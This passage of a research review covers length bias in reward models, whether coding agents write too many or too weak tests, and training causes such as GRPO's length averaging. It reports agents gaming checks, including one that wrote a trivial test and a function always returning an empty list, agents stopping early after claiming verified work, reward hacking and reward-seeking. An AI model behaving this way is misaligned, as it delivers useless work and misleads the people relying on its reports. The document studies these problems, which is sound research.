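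The effect of shorter answers on the AI judges' preferences varied widely. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. The judges still preferred the result to the standard policy 49% of the time, so the extra 100 or so tokens had made almost no difference to them. On RLCD, the same change cut only 12 tokens, and the judges preferred the result just 41% of the time.

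Changing the preference data had the most striking effect, but only on Stack. After training with the balanced Stack data, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. So reinforcement learning can produce shorter and apparently better answers when the reward model has something other than length to learn. On RLCD, where balancing had hardly changed the reward model, the policy's answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82, and the judges preferred the standard policy's.

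The researchers also tried a less direct change, adding comparisons in which the preferred answer responded to the prompt and the rejected one came from a different prompt. These comparisons train the reward model to favour relevant answers and carry no particular information about length. The reward model's correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. The policies still wrote longer answers than the starting models, and on RLCD their answers were even longer than under standard training.

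These results suggest that the main problem lies in the reward models and their data. The researchers also checked whether this problem was specific to their setup. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate than the smaller ones, and DPO also produced longer answers on all three datasets.

### Reward models since 2025

Many developers now choose their training data to avoid length bias, but that has not always been enough. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, a widely used public collection. The preferred examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707, including the prompt. The reward model's scores on a separate benchmark still had a correlation of 0.533 with length.

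Li and colleagues conclude that standard training can pick up a "longer is better" rule even when the data contain no explicit preference for length. Their averages don't quite prove this, and it would help to know how often raters chose the longer answer. If the preferred answer were 50 tokens longer in nine pairs out of ten and 1,300 tokens shorter in the tenth, preferred answers would be 85 tokens shorter on average, even though raters had chosen the longer one 90% of the time. The finding does fit the RLCD result, where balancing the data left most of the correlation in place.

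A correlation also can't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) designed a more controlled test. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, they had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to be more verbose. Because any rewriting can change the style, they also had the model rewrite the verbose version to be concise, and they compared the two rewrites. They made similar pairs for four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

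The test covered four reward models trained on the same version of the Skywork data and three commercial language models used as AI judges. The models preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and across all five features the models disagreed with the majority of them in 39.4% of cases. Random guessing would produce 50% disagreement.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature predicted which answer was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. But the features varied a lot, with disagreement above 50% for jargon and vagueness and only about 15% for list formatting.

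The result for lists shows that an enlarged preference is not always a mistake. In a sample of the training data where only one of two answers was structured as a list, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, where the content was the same, the reward models scored the list higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People's preference for lists had been strong all along, but differences in quality between ordinary answers had partly hidden it.

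Raters choose the longer answer 56% of the time in ordinary data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no sign that they would choose it far more often if everything else were equal, since the link between length and people's choices was about the same in the controlled pairs as in the training data.

But their verbose answers added some information as well as padding. In one example, a sentence listing three benefits of exercise became a much longer one that also recommended at least 30 minutes a day and mentioned the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers might reasonably prefer the longer version.

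The newest reward models can have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. Each problem had a correct solution and an incorrect one, both averaging under 200 words. They also had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should prefer both the short and the long correct solutions to the incorrect one.

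| Reward model | Chose the short correct solution | Chose the long correct solution | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

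DeBERTa, a model from 2023, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The other four models did worse when the correct solution was long, and AllenAI's chose at close to chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the curated data that the models' developers had used to remove the preference for verbosity. Many people would also dislike a 477-word solution to a school maths problem, but they would be unlikely to choose a wrong answer to avoid it.

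The last two columns come from other tests, on more varied prompts. The correlation across prompts pools answers to many questions, and by that measure all five models still favour length. The correlation within prompts, which compares 64 answers to the same question, is much smaller. Singhal and colleagues also used a within-prompt measure, so their figures of 0.55 to 0.72 are best compared with the last column.

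The within-prompt figure is also more relevant to training. Questions with long answers tend to get high scores, but a policy cannot choose its prompts, so it can raise its score only through differences between possible answers to the same question. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.533 covers many prompts, and they do not describe averaging it prompt by prompt, so it may overstate how much a policy could gain from writing more.

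DeBERTa is old and clearly biased on the maths problems, yet its within-prompt correlation is only 0.17. The low correlations may therefore be partly due to the test, in which a single small language model wrote all 64 answers. This makes it doubtful that they show reward models have largely overcome length bias since 2023.

Fein and colleagues did not use these reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much longer the answers would become. Even a weak correlation could matter if the KL penalty is also weak. With the invented figures used earlier, if the correlation were lowered from 0.6 to 0.1, the average answer would still grow from 100 tokens to 130 at β = 0.1, and to 250 at β = 0.02.

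## Do coding agents write more tests than they need?

Researchers have traced the preference for length from raters' choices to a trained model's answers, but nobody has done the same for tests. In the studies so far, researchers have examined how many tests finished coding agents write and what those tests achieve, but they did not control how the agents were trained.

Permanent tests create more work for developers than temporary ones. An agent may write a short script to reproduce a bug, run it a few times and leave it out of the final change. This uses tokens and makes the user wait, but nobody has to maintain the script later. When an agent adds a test to the codebase, developers also have to review and maintain it. The most informative experiment is about temporary tests, while most studies of real projects are about permanent ones.

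### Six models and 500 issues

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, which are problems reported in open-source Python projects. The models came from the six families that led one of the benchmark's public rankings in December 2025. Each worked through mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands. Its instructions recommended testing edge cases but left the model to decide whether, when and how to test. An issue counted as solved if the model's fix passed the benchmark's own tests.

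| Model | Issues where it wrote a test file | Average number of test files on those issues | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 3.5 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 3.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 3.7 | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 of the 500 issues, yet it solved nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote one for 418. The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that the tests did harm. GPT-5.2 may also have tested its work without writing test files. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names marked them as tests, so they missed short checks typed into the command line and runs of a project's existing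 tests.

Comparing runs of the same model gives a different impression. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76% of the issues where it wrote a test file and 68% of those where it didn't. DeepSeek solved 63% and 40%. But a run that goes wrong early may end with neither a test file nor a working fix, which would produce such a gap even if the tests were useless. Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect, making tests look less useful. Agents that had written test files ran them an average of 6.5 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.8 times on issues they solved, probably because harder issues took more attempts.

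The agents often used these files to find out how a program behaved, as programmers do when they debug, rather than to test it in the usual sense. Excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few files to analyse, the models wrote 44,196 print statements, which only display a value for the agent to judge, and 8,796 assertions, which check a condition automatically and fail if it is false. Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints showed content such as function results or intermediate values. A rater who saw only the final fix would not see these prints, so a wish to show effort does not easily explain them.

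### What the test files were worth

Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with new instructions to see what happened when the agents tested more or less. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts. On 93% of issues, GPT-5.2 wrote a test file where it had not written one before. Gemini did the same on 37%, which was nearly all the issues where it had previously written none. Kimi stopped writing test files on 68% of issues and DeepSeek on 75%.

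| Model | New instruction | Change in issues solved, out of 500 | 95% confidence interval | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0 | −14 to +14 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | −5 | −17 to +7 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | −13 | −32 to +6 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | −9 | −29 to +11 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

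Gemini's token use barely changed, and chance could explain the difference. Kimi's savings were large because it took fewer steps and had less text to read at each one. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each set of instructions, but with the second set it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the test files made no difference. With the new instruction, Kimi solved 43 issues it had previously failed and failed 56 it had previously solved, a net loss of 13. If the instruction had no effect, each of those 99 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. The net loss would have had to reach about 20 issues to pass the usual 5% threshold, so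 an experiment of this size would usually miss a real loss of 13. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that the agents are equally effective under the new instructions.

The effect may have been larger for DeepSeek. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing test files, it failed to solve 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it hadn't. However, it had written test files for all of these issues the first time, and it had done unusually well on issues where it did so, so some decline was likely on a second attempt anyway.

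Whether the tests were excessive depends on how much the agents saved for each solution they lost. Kimi used 327,760 fewer input tokens per issue, or about 164 million over the whole benchmark, which is 12.6 million for each of the 13 solutions it lost. DeepSeek saved 11.6 million input tokens per lost solution. Kimi also saved about 250,000 output tokens per lost solution, and DeepSeek about 400,000. At hypothetical prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, each model saved about $7 per lost solution.

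Seven dollars buys only a few minutes of a programmer's time, so if the losses were real, most developers would do better to pay for the tests, unless waiting for them was a serious problem. If the true effect was zero, the tests wasted tokens. At the worst end of Kimi's confidence interval, the agent saves less than $3 for each lost solution. At the other end, it solves more issues for less money. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether Kimi was over-testing, even though halving its input tokens looks like a clear improvement.

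The case against extra tests is a little stronger for GPT-5.2, which used more tokens but solved no more issues. At the same invented prices, though, the extra tokens cost only about $10 across all 500 issues, so solving one or two more could have covered the cost.

Other factors may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues ran each set of instructions only once per issue, and some of the original runs used different versions of mini-SWE-agent or accessed the model through a different service. The instruction to Kimi and DeepSeek also ruled out all new scripts, so it may have made debugging harder as well as reducing testing.

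### Tests that developers keep

Most studies of permanent tests examine pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers review and then merge or reject. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 showed signs that a coding agent had taken part.

Across all the projects combined, pull requests with and without agents changed test code about equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%. But the pull requests with agents came mostly from projects that test less. Within a typical project, and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of pull requests with agents changed test code, compared with 45.8% of those without. The gap was widest for changes of a few dozen lines, which developers often submit without tests.

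Pull requests made with agents were more likely than those by people alone to add a test (by about 7 to 10 percentage points), and less likely to change an existing test (by 5 to 8 points) or delete one (by 1 to 4 points). The gap in deletions appeared mainly in large changes. At 1,000 lines, 14.2% of the human pull requests deleted a test unrelated to the code they changed, compared with 9.2% of those with agents. If this pattern continues, test suites will grow faster and keep more tests that should have been removed.

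But agents can write more tests than people do without writing too many. Milanese and colleagues cite research on 61 Java projects from before coding agents, which found that in half of the projects, fewer than a quarter of bug fixes also changed the tests. Developers in such projects may have been testing too little. Agents added the most extra tests in projects where developers rarely added any, which could mean that the agents were adding tests the projects needed. But the typical project in the sample was small, with three contributors, and may not have needed many tests, so the agents could also have been ignoring a reasonable decision to write few.

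It is also unclear from the pull requests whether a developer asked for the tests or the agent added them unprompted. Reviewers may have removed surplus tests before merging, in which case the agents wrote more tests than appear in the data.

Individually, the agents' tests were much like those of human developers. They averaged 12.1 lines, compared with 12.5, and tests with any assertions averaged about 2.4 in both groups. Tests with no explicit check, which can fail only if the code crashes, made up 6.4% of those added with agents and 10.6% of those added by people alone. Human developers may put more of their checks in separate helper functions, which Milanese and colleagues did not count, and this could explain part of the difference.

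Mocks may be an exception. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* reports that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests, based on more than 1.2 million changes made in 2025 across 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in Java, but their estimate was imprecise.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares about 180,000 test files by agents with 25,000 by people. The agents' files were in some ways more thorough, checking almost twice the variety of edge cases and more often testing what happens when a value is missing. But they also more often relied on things like reading and writing files, which can make a test flaky, meaning that it sometimes fails even though the code has not changed. The share at risk was 41% for agents and 30% for people. When an extra test is flaky, developers lose time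 investigating failures that have nothing to do with their work. If the two sets of files came from different projects, some of these differences may reflect the projects rather than the agents.

### Tests that miss the changed code

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of coding agents' new code the tests ran. They collected 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by five agents. Of those that changed non-test code, 50.4% included no test changes.

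For merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, Dipongkor and colleagues ran the project's test suite with and without the agent's test changes. Those changes raised the share of new lines that the tests ran from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage improved in only 23 of the 64 Java pull requests and 136 of the 605 Python ones.

When Java pull requests brought no improvement, it was often because the existing tests already covered every new line. The same was true of only 8% of the Python pull requests with no improvement. In 75% of them, the agent had added tests that did not cover the lines it had changed.

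A test that runs no new lines can still be useful, because it may try a harder input or protect older behaviour. But the agents had plenty of untested code to cover. In 65% of the Python pull requests that the researchers could run, the existing tests did not run a single changed line. Error-handling code was especially poorly tested. Tests missed 81% of such lines in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

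Human developers may not do any better. Milanese and colleagues compared agents with people, which Dipongkor and colleagues did not, in the 95 Java projects they could build and run. They found no difference in how well tests covered the code that a pull request changed. When a pull request contained only tests, the agents' tests covered 11 percentage points less of the classes (units of code) they ran than human tests did, but only 11 projects had enough data for this comparison. They also describe an earlier study, *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents' tests were slightly longer than human tests, with more assertions and simpler logic, and improved coverage about as much.

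### Agents that stop too soon

Some agents write too few tests, which should rarely happen if they had simply learned to add more. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged none ready to merge.

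The agent failed to write adequate tests for major parts of the task in 14 of those 15 attempts, including all four that passed the developers' tests. METR estimated that someone would need an average of 26 minutes to get each of the four ready to merge, including the time to fix other problems such as missing documentation. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji. The human developer had written 26 tests for it, covering ten kinds of input.

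METR's choice of tasks made a shortage of tests more likely. Both projects have high standards, and METR selected tasks for which the human solution came with its own tests. METR points out that many software projects have lower standards. The model is also old now, and METR ran it in a basic agent program. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to write too many tests.

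A later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Chen and colleagues' experiment counted any fix that passed those tests as a success, so writing test files might have made the agents' fixes better or worse in ways that the experiment did not measure.

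Some agents stop early even when asked for as many useful tests as possible. Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) call this lazy generation in *SCATE*. For example, they asked Google's Gemini CLI to write tests that covered as much of a piece of Java code as possible. The agent reported that it had generated and verified the tests. When they asked about coverage, it said the tests ran about 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches, the alternative paths the code can take at each decision.

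Gu and colleagues built a supervisor program that checks coverage after each round of work. It then tells the agent to continue as before, analyse the difficult code more closely or stop, weighing the gain in coverage against the price of the tokens. The supervisor raised line coverage by 32.3% for Gemini CLI and by 6.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code, so the agents had been stopping when they could still have covered more code. But Gu and colleagues had asked for maximum coverage, which few developers want for every change. The agent that stopped at 42% failed to follow that instruction, but it would not necessarily write too few tests in ordinary work.

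In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a similar problem from experience of training such systems. An agent would guess how its evaluators were likely to check its work, add one or two easy tests of its own and finish as soon as they passed. In an example Fu gives from Google DeepMind, an agent tests that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list, which passes the test but is useless. Fu gives no figures for how often the agents stopped early, so Fu's report shows only that it happens.

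### Too many and too weak

An agent can write too many tests and still leave the difficult cases untested. Suppose a function is meant to reverse a word but returns it unchanged. Tests with "level", "noon" and "radar" will all pass, because these words read the same in both directions. At the earlier invented figure of ten minutes each, ten such tests would take 100 minutes of people's time and miss a fault that a single test with "stop" would find.

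Something very similar happened in an experiment that the programmer Dan Luu published in September 2026. Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, in the programming language Rust. Luu tried 26 sets of instructions, most of which named a testing method or tool, and four longer sets of guidance. Luu ran each 160 times, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting, and used hidden tests to check whether each finished program was correct.

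Telling the agent to use Rust's built-in test framework doubled the number of tests at medium effort and raised it by 25% at the higher effort setting, but the programs were not correct more often. Asking for test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code it checks, also doubled the number of tests, and the results were worse than average. Agents given no instructions about testing did well above average.

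Luu examined the runs to find out why the extra tests had not helped. Zstd reads some of its data in the reverse of the order in which it was written, and agents often got this wrong. One agent identified the risk and wrote a test for it, but the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed and the fault remained. Zstd can also split data into four streams, and many agents tested this with four identical streams, which is an easy case.

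More sophisticated methods did not solve the problem. Luu told agents to use QuickCheck, which generates random inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. In 63 of 160 runs, the agents checked only one rule. Many agents also fed completely random data to the program, which rejected it as invalid before reaching the complicated code. In another set of runs, ten agents generated random inputs with a valid structure, and five of those agents found real bugs.

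The highest-scoring guidance was a short set of instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes. It told agents to think in advance about likely mistakes and to choose checks whose results would change if they had made one. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, because many of the differences could be random and agents only partly followed the guidance. The experiment also focused on one unusually intricate task. Still, it shows that the number of tests can double without any visible gain in correctness, and the individual runs contain a convincing explanation.

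A test can also repeat the mistake it should catch. An agent that has misread a specification may write the wrong behaviour into the code and then write a test that expects that behaviour. In experiments where language models wrote both the code and the tests, tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

Luu's agents did worse when they wrote the tests first. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that difficult cases are harder to identify before the code exists. Luu also asked agents to use differential testing, which compares two implementations of the same thing. None of them built two complete versions, and those that duplicated part of the work tended to make the same mistake twice, which a comparison can't catch.

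Ten tests of the same easy case are over-testing, even if the program needs a harder test that nobody has written. Writing fewer tests would save work but would not make the program any safer. An agent may also write no tests for one change and a dozen for the next, so an average that looks reasonable can hide both faults.

### The missing link to ratings

Raters could have caused this mixture. A rater who sees ten tests pass without checking what they cover may well prefer them to a single good one. Training on such choices would reward writing many tests that are easy to pass. But none of these studies shows that this happened, because none examined the ratings used to train the agents or compared the same model with and without preference training.

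Chen and colleagues' results show that many other things can affect whether agents write tests. The models differed greatly in how often they wrote test files, and short instructions were enough to make them start or stop writing tests on a large share of the issues. The original instructions already encouraged testing.

Developers' decisions on whether to merge real pull requests offer some indirect evidence. Haque, Ingale and Csallner, in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 33,500 pull requests by coding agents and found that the share with tests rose from 31% to 52% over time. Developers did not consistently favour pull requests with tests. Among those linked to a reported issue, they merged 74% of Claude's pull requests that had tests and 68% of those that did not. The figures were 82% with tests and 93% without for OpenAI's Codex, and 26% and 61% for the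 coding agent Devin.

These figures do not show that the tests made developers less likely to merge, because pull requests with tests were also larger and may have involved harder problems. But the people deciding whether to merge would have had to maintain the tests afterwards. If raters without that burden looked at the same pull requests and clearly preferred the ones with tests, that would be much better evidence that ratings are affected when raters don't see the work that tests create. No one has reported such a comparison.

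## Other causes of long answers and extra tests

Raters who overlook the downsides of long answers and extra tests are only one possible cause of both. A model can learn to write at length even if no human has ever rated it, and a habit in a finished model may have several causes at once. But the different explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments could separate them.

### Training on checked answers

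The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward came from automatic checks rather than a reward model. It depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format, so human preferences played no part. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's reasoning grew steadily longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

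Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find the right answer, and the reward includes no penalty for extra tokens. Suppose a second check lengthens an answer from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and raises its chance of being right from 80% to 81%. The average reward rises by 0.01, so training favours the second check, although many users would prefer the faster answer.

An automatic check therefore takes no account of cost, like a rater who feels none of it. But it doesn't reward text that makes an answer look more thorough or convincing without making it more accurate, as a person may.

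The KL penalty can discourage length indirectly. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the penalty adds up over an answer, so once a policy has moved away from its starting model, longer answers tend to lose more reward. Developers have less need for this penalty when a rule-based checker scores the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because such a checker stays accurate however much the policy changes.

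Checked rewards do not always make answers longer. Over a short stretch of training, length changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that covariance is

Cov(length, reward) = p(1 − p)(L_right − L_wrong)

where p is the share of answers that are right, and L_right and L_wrong are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. Answers should therefore grow when the right ones are longer and shrink when they are shorter. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same condition for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used.

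Right answers are often shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) report in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,204 tokens when it solved a problem from the MATH500 benchmark and 10,436 when it failed. These averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, and the longer answer may still be the better one in that comparison.

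An automatic reward can remove most of a model's reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training with rewards based on the log-probability of a reference answer. On tasks whose answers a program could not verify, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The researchers have no complete explanation, but shorter reasoning tended to receive higher rewards early in training.

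### How GRPO can favour long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers may come from the way GRPO averages over tokens. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives answer i an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the answer's reward, and mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving out a step that limits the size of each update, training then maximises

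(1/G) · Σ_i (1/|o_i|) · Σ_t ρ_i,t · A_i

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρ_i,t is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. Training raises the probability of the answer's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Dividing by |o_i| gives each token in a long answer less influence.

Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. GRPO therefore favours longer answers when the model is wrong, because the penalty per token is smaller. It favours shorter answers when the model is right, because the reward per token is larger.

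Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation. In the example, every token in either wrong answer would then have the same weight.

They tested both versions by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths questions. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks. The averaging therefore caused only part of the growth.

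The same problem may affect preference training. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm widely used for RLHF, and found a similar division by length in all of them. Researchers who used such code could blame the reward model for longer answers that were partly caused by the algorithm. However, when Singhal and colleagues trained on a reward for harmlessness, the answers did not get longer, so the reward mattered in their experiments.

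Fatemi and colleagues agree about the direction of the effect but dispute the reasoning. They point out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. They argue instead that when an answer has a negative advantage, training makes the token that ends it less likely, so the model becomes less likely to stop there.

They also trained a model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had never solved. Every answer earned the same reward of −0.5, yet the training loss fell as the answers grew longer. The model could not have been learning that longer answers were more accurate, because none of them was right. With GRPO, these rewards would not have changed the model, because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

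*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides further evidence that wrong answers contribute to the growth in length. With a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from right ones.

The effect may often be small. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO model with a later one on 100 school maths problems. Right answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew 5%, from 281 to 295. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap in length between right and wrong answers after GRPO training of another small model, although harder problems could explain part of it.

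Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, also consider the bias in GRPO minor, because right and wrong answers usually have roughly balanced effects on each update. But they show that the choice of algorithm can greatly affect answer length. When they trained the same model twice, changing only the loss function (the formula that training minimises), its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with a related algorithm, GSPO.

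The choice of training questions also affected answer length, even with no human raters involved. With GSPO, answers became shorter when the researchers trained on a broad set of science questions, but longer when they added harder maths problems.

If the averaging causes the extra length, it should appear mainly in wrong answers and disappear when developers correct the formula. If raters cause it, good answers should get longer too, whichever algorithm developers use.

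### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Most of these results concern reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning adds to the user's token use and waiting time, but the user may never read it. Long reasoning is therefore weak evidence that raters like long answers, especially if they saw only the final text.

For its later model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek continued to use automatic checks on reasoning tasks and added a reward model for helpfulness on general requests. This reward model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. An AI judge supplied the preference data, and DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length to reduce length bias. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

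The reasoning and the answer are not fully separate, because one model writes both and a habit learned in one could spread to the other. But researchers who want to know what raters caused should still measure the length of each separately.

Coding agents have a similar division between temporary and permanent tests. If training rewards an agent only when its code passes a hidden set of tests, temporary tests can help it find mistakes before it finishes. This reward gives the agent no reason either to keep those tests in the final change or to delete them, but raters who are impressed by visible tests would give it a reason to keep them.

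### Habits learned from people

People also write more than their readers need, because first drafts tend to be too long and cutting them takes effort. A model that learns to predict human text will pick up some of this wordiness, as well as the habits of programmers who add tests to their changes.

If imitation is the cause, the habit should already be present before preference training begins. There is good evidence of this for one form of long reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It already sometimes reconsidered its work, using phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a habit the model already had.

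The evidence for tests is less direct. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may write tests as a "habitual software-development routine". They sorted the assertions in the agents' test files by type and found similar proportions across five models from different companies. Between 35% and 43% checked for an exact value, but only 3% to 8% checked a relationship, such as whether a number fell within a range. The researchers suggest that relational checks may be rarer in the tests the models imitate. The proportions could also be similar because all five models worked on the same issues.

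Imitation explains where a model starts better than how it changes. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the starting models had already learned from example answers, and their outputs still grew longer during reinforcement learning. In Milanese and colleagues' study, agents added tests more often than people did in the same projects, so they were not simply copying those developers. They may have learned from other projects that test more.

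A model can also pick up habits by training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so these models could learn long reasoning without the same reinforcement learning. In the same way, a model whose developers collected no preference data could still learn verbosity from one whose raters had favoured long answers.

### Instructions in the surrounding program

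A model may test more because the program running it adds instructions to test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' default prompt included "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust."

All six models received this instruction, so it cannot explain why they differed so much in how often they wrote test files. But instructions do have some effect, since changing the prompt often changed what the models did.

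The experiment does not show how much that one sentence contributed, because the researchers removed it only in the runs where they also banned new test files. A cleaner experiment would delete only that sentence. If the agents then wrote far fewer tests, the sentence would be a large part of the cause. If they wrote about as many as before, the habit would have to come from training or from other parts of the prompt.

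The two explanations can also combine. Training determines how strongly a model responds to an instruction, so raters who reward thoroughness could teach it to treat a mild suggestion as a demand for a full set of tests.

### One answer for many readers

A long answer may serve its readers well as a group even if each of them finds much of it unnecessary. Suppose a guide has ten paragraphs, and each one takes everyone 15 seconds to read but saves 60 seconds for the 40% of readers who need it. The average reader needs only four of them, but each paragraph saves an average of 24 seconds per reader, more than the 15 it takes to read, so all ten are worth keeping.

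In this example, raters could fully account for reading time and still prefer the long version on average. Each reader gains about 90 seconds from the full guide, but would gain 180 from a version with only the four paragraphs they need. They lose the difference because the writer doesn't know who the reader is.

This argument is stronger for a public guide than for a chatbot, which usually answers one person and can ask what they need. It applies to chatbots mainly when a question is ambiguous. John Schulman has suggested that training on single messages encourages complete answers. That fits this argument, because a model that cannot rely on a follow-up has to cover several possible needs.

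Permanent tests also serve many people. One may help a developer who changes the payment code next month, and another may help someone who updates a library next year. A reviewer who expects to do neither could reasonably see both tests as clutter.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In the PRISM dataset, some people asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones. A direct test would be to give the model more information about the reader. Its answers should become shorter and more specific if they were long to suit many people, but they might stay long if the model had learned that length earns higher ratings.

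### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning which outputs earn rewards, some models may learn to represent their grader and base their behaviour on what they believe it rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

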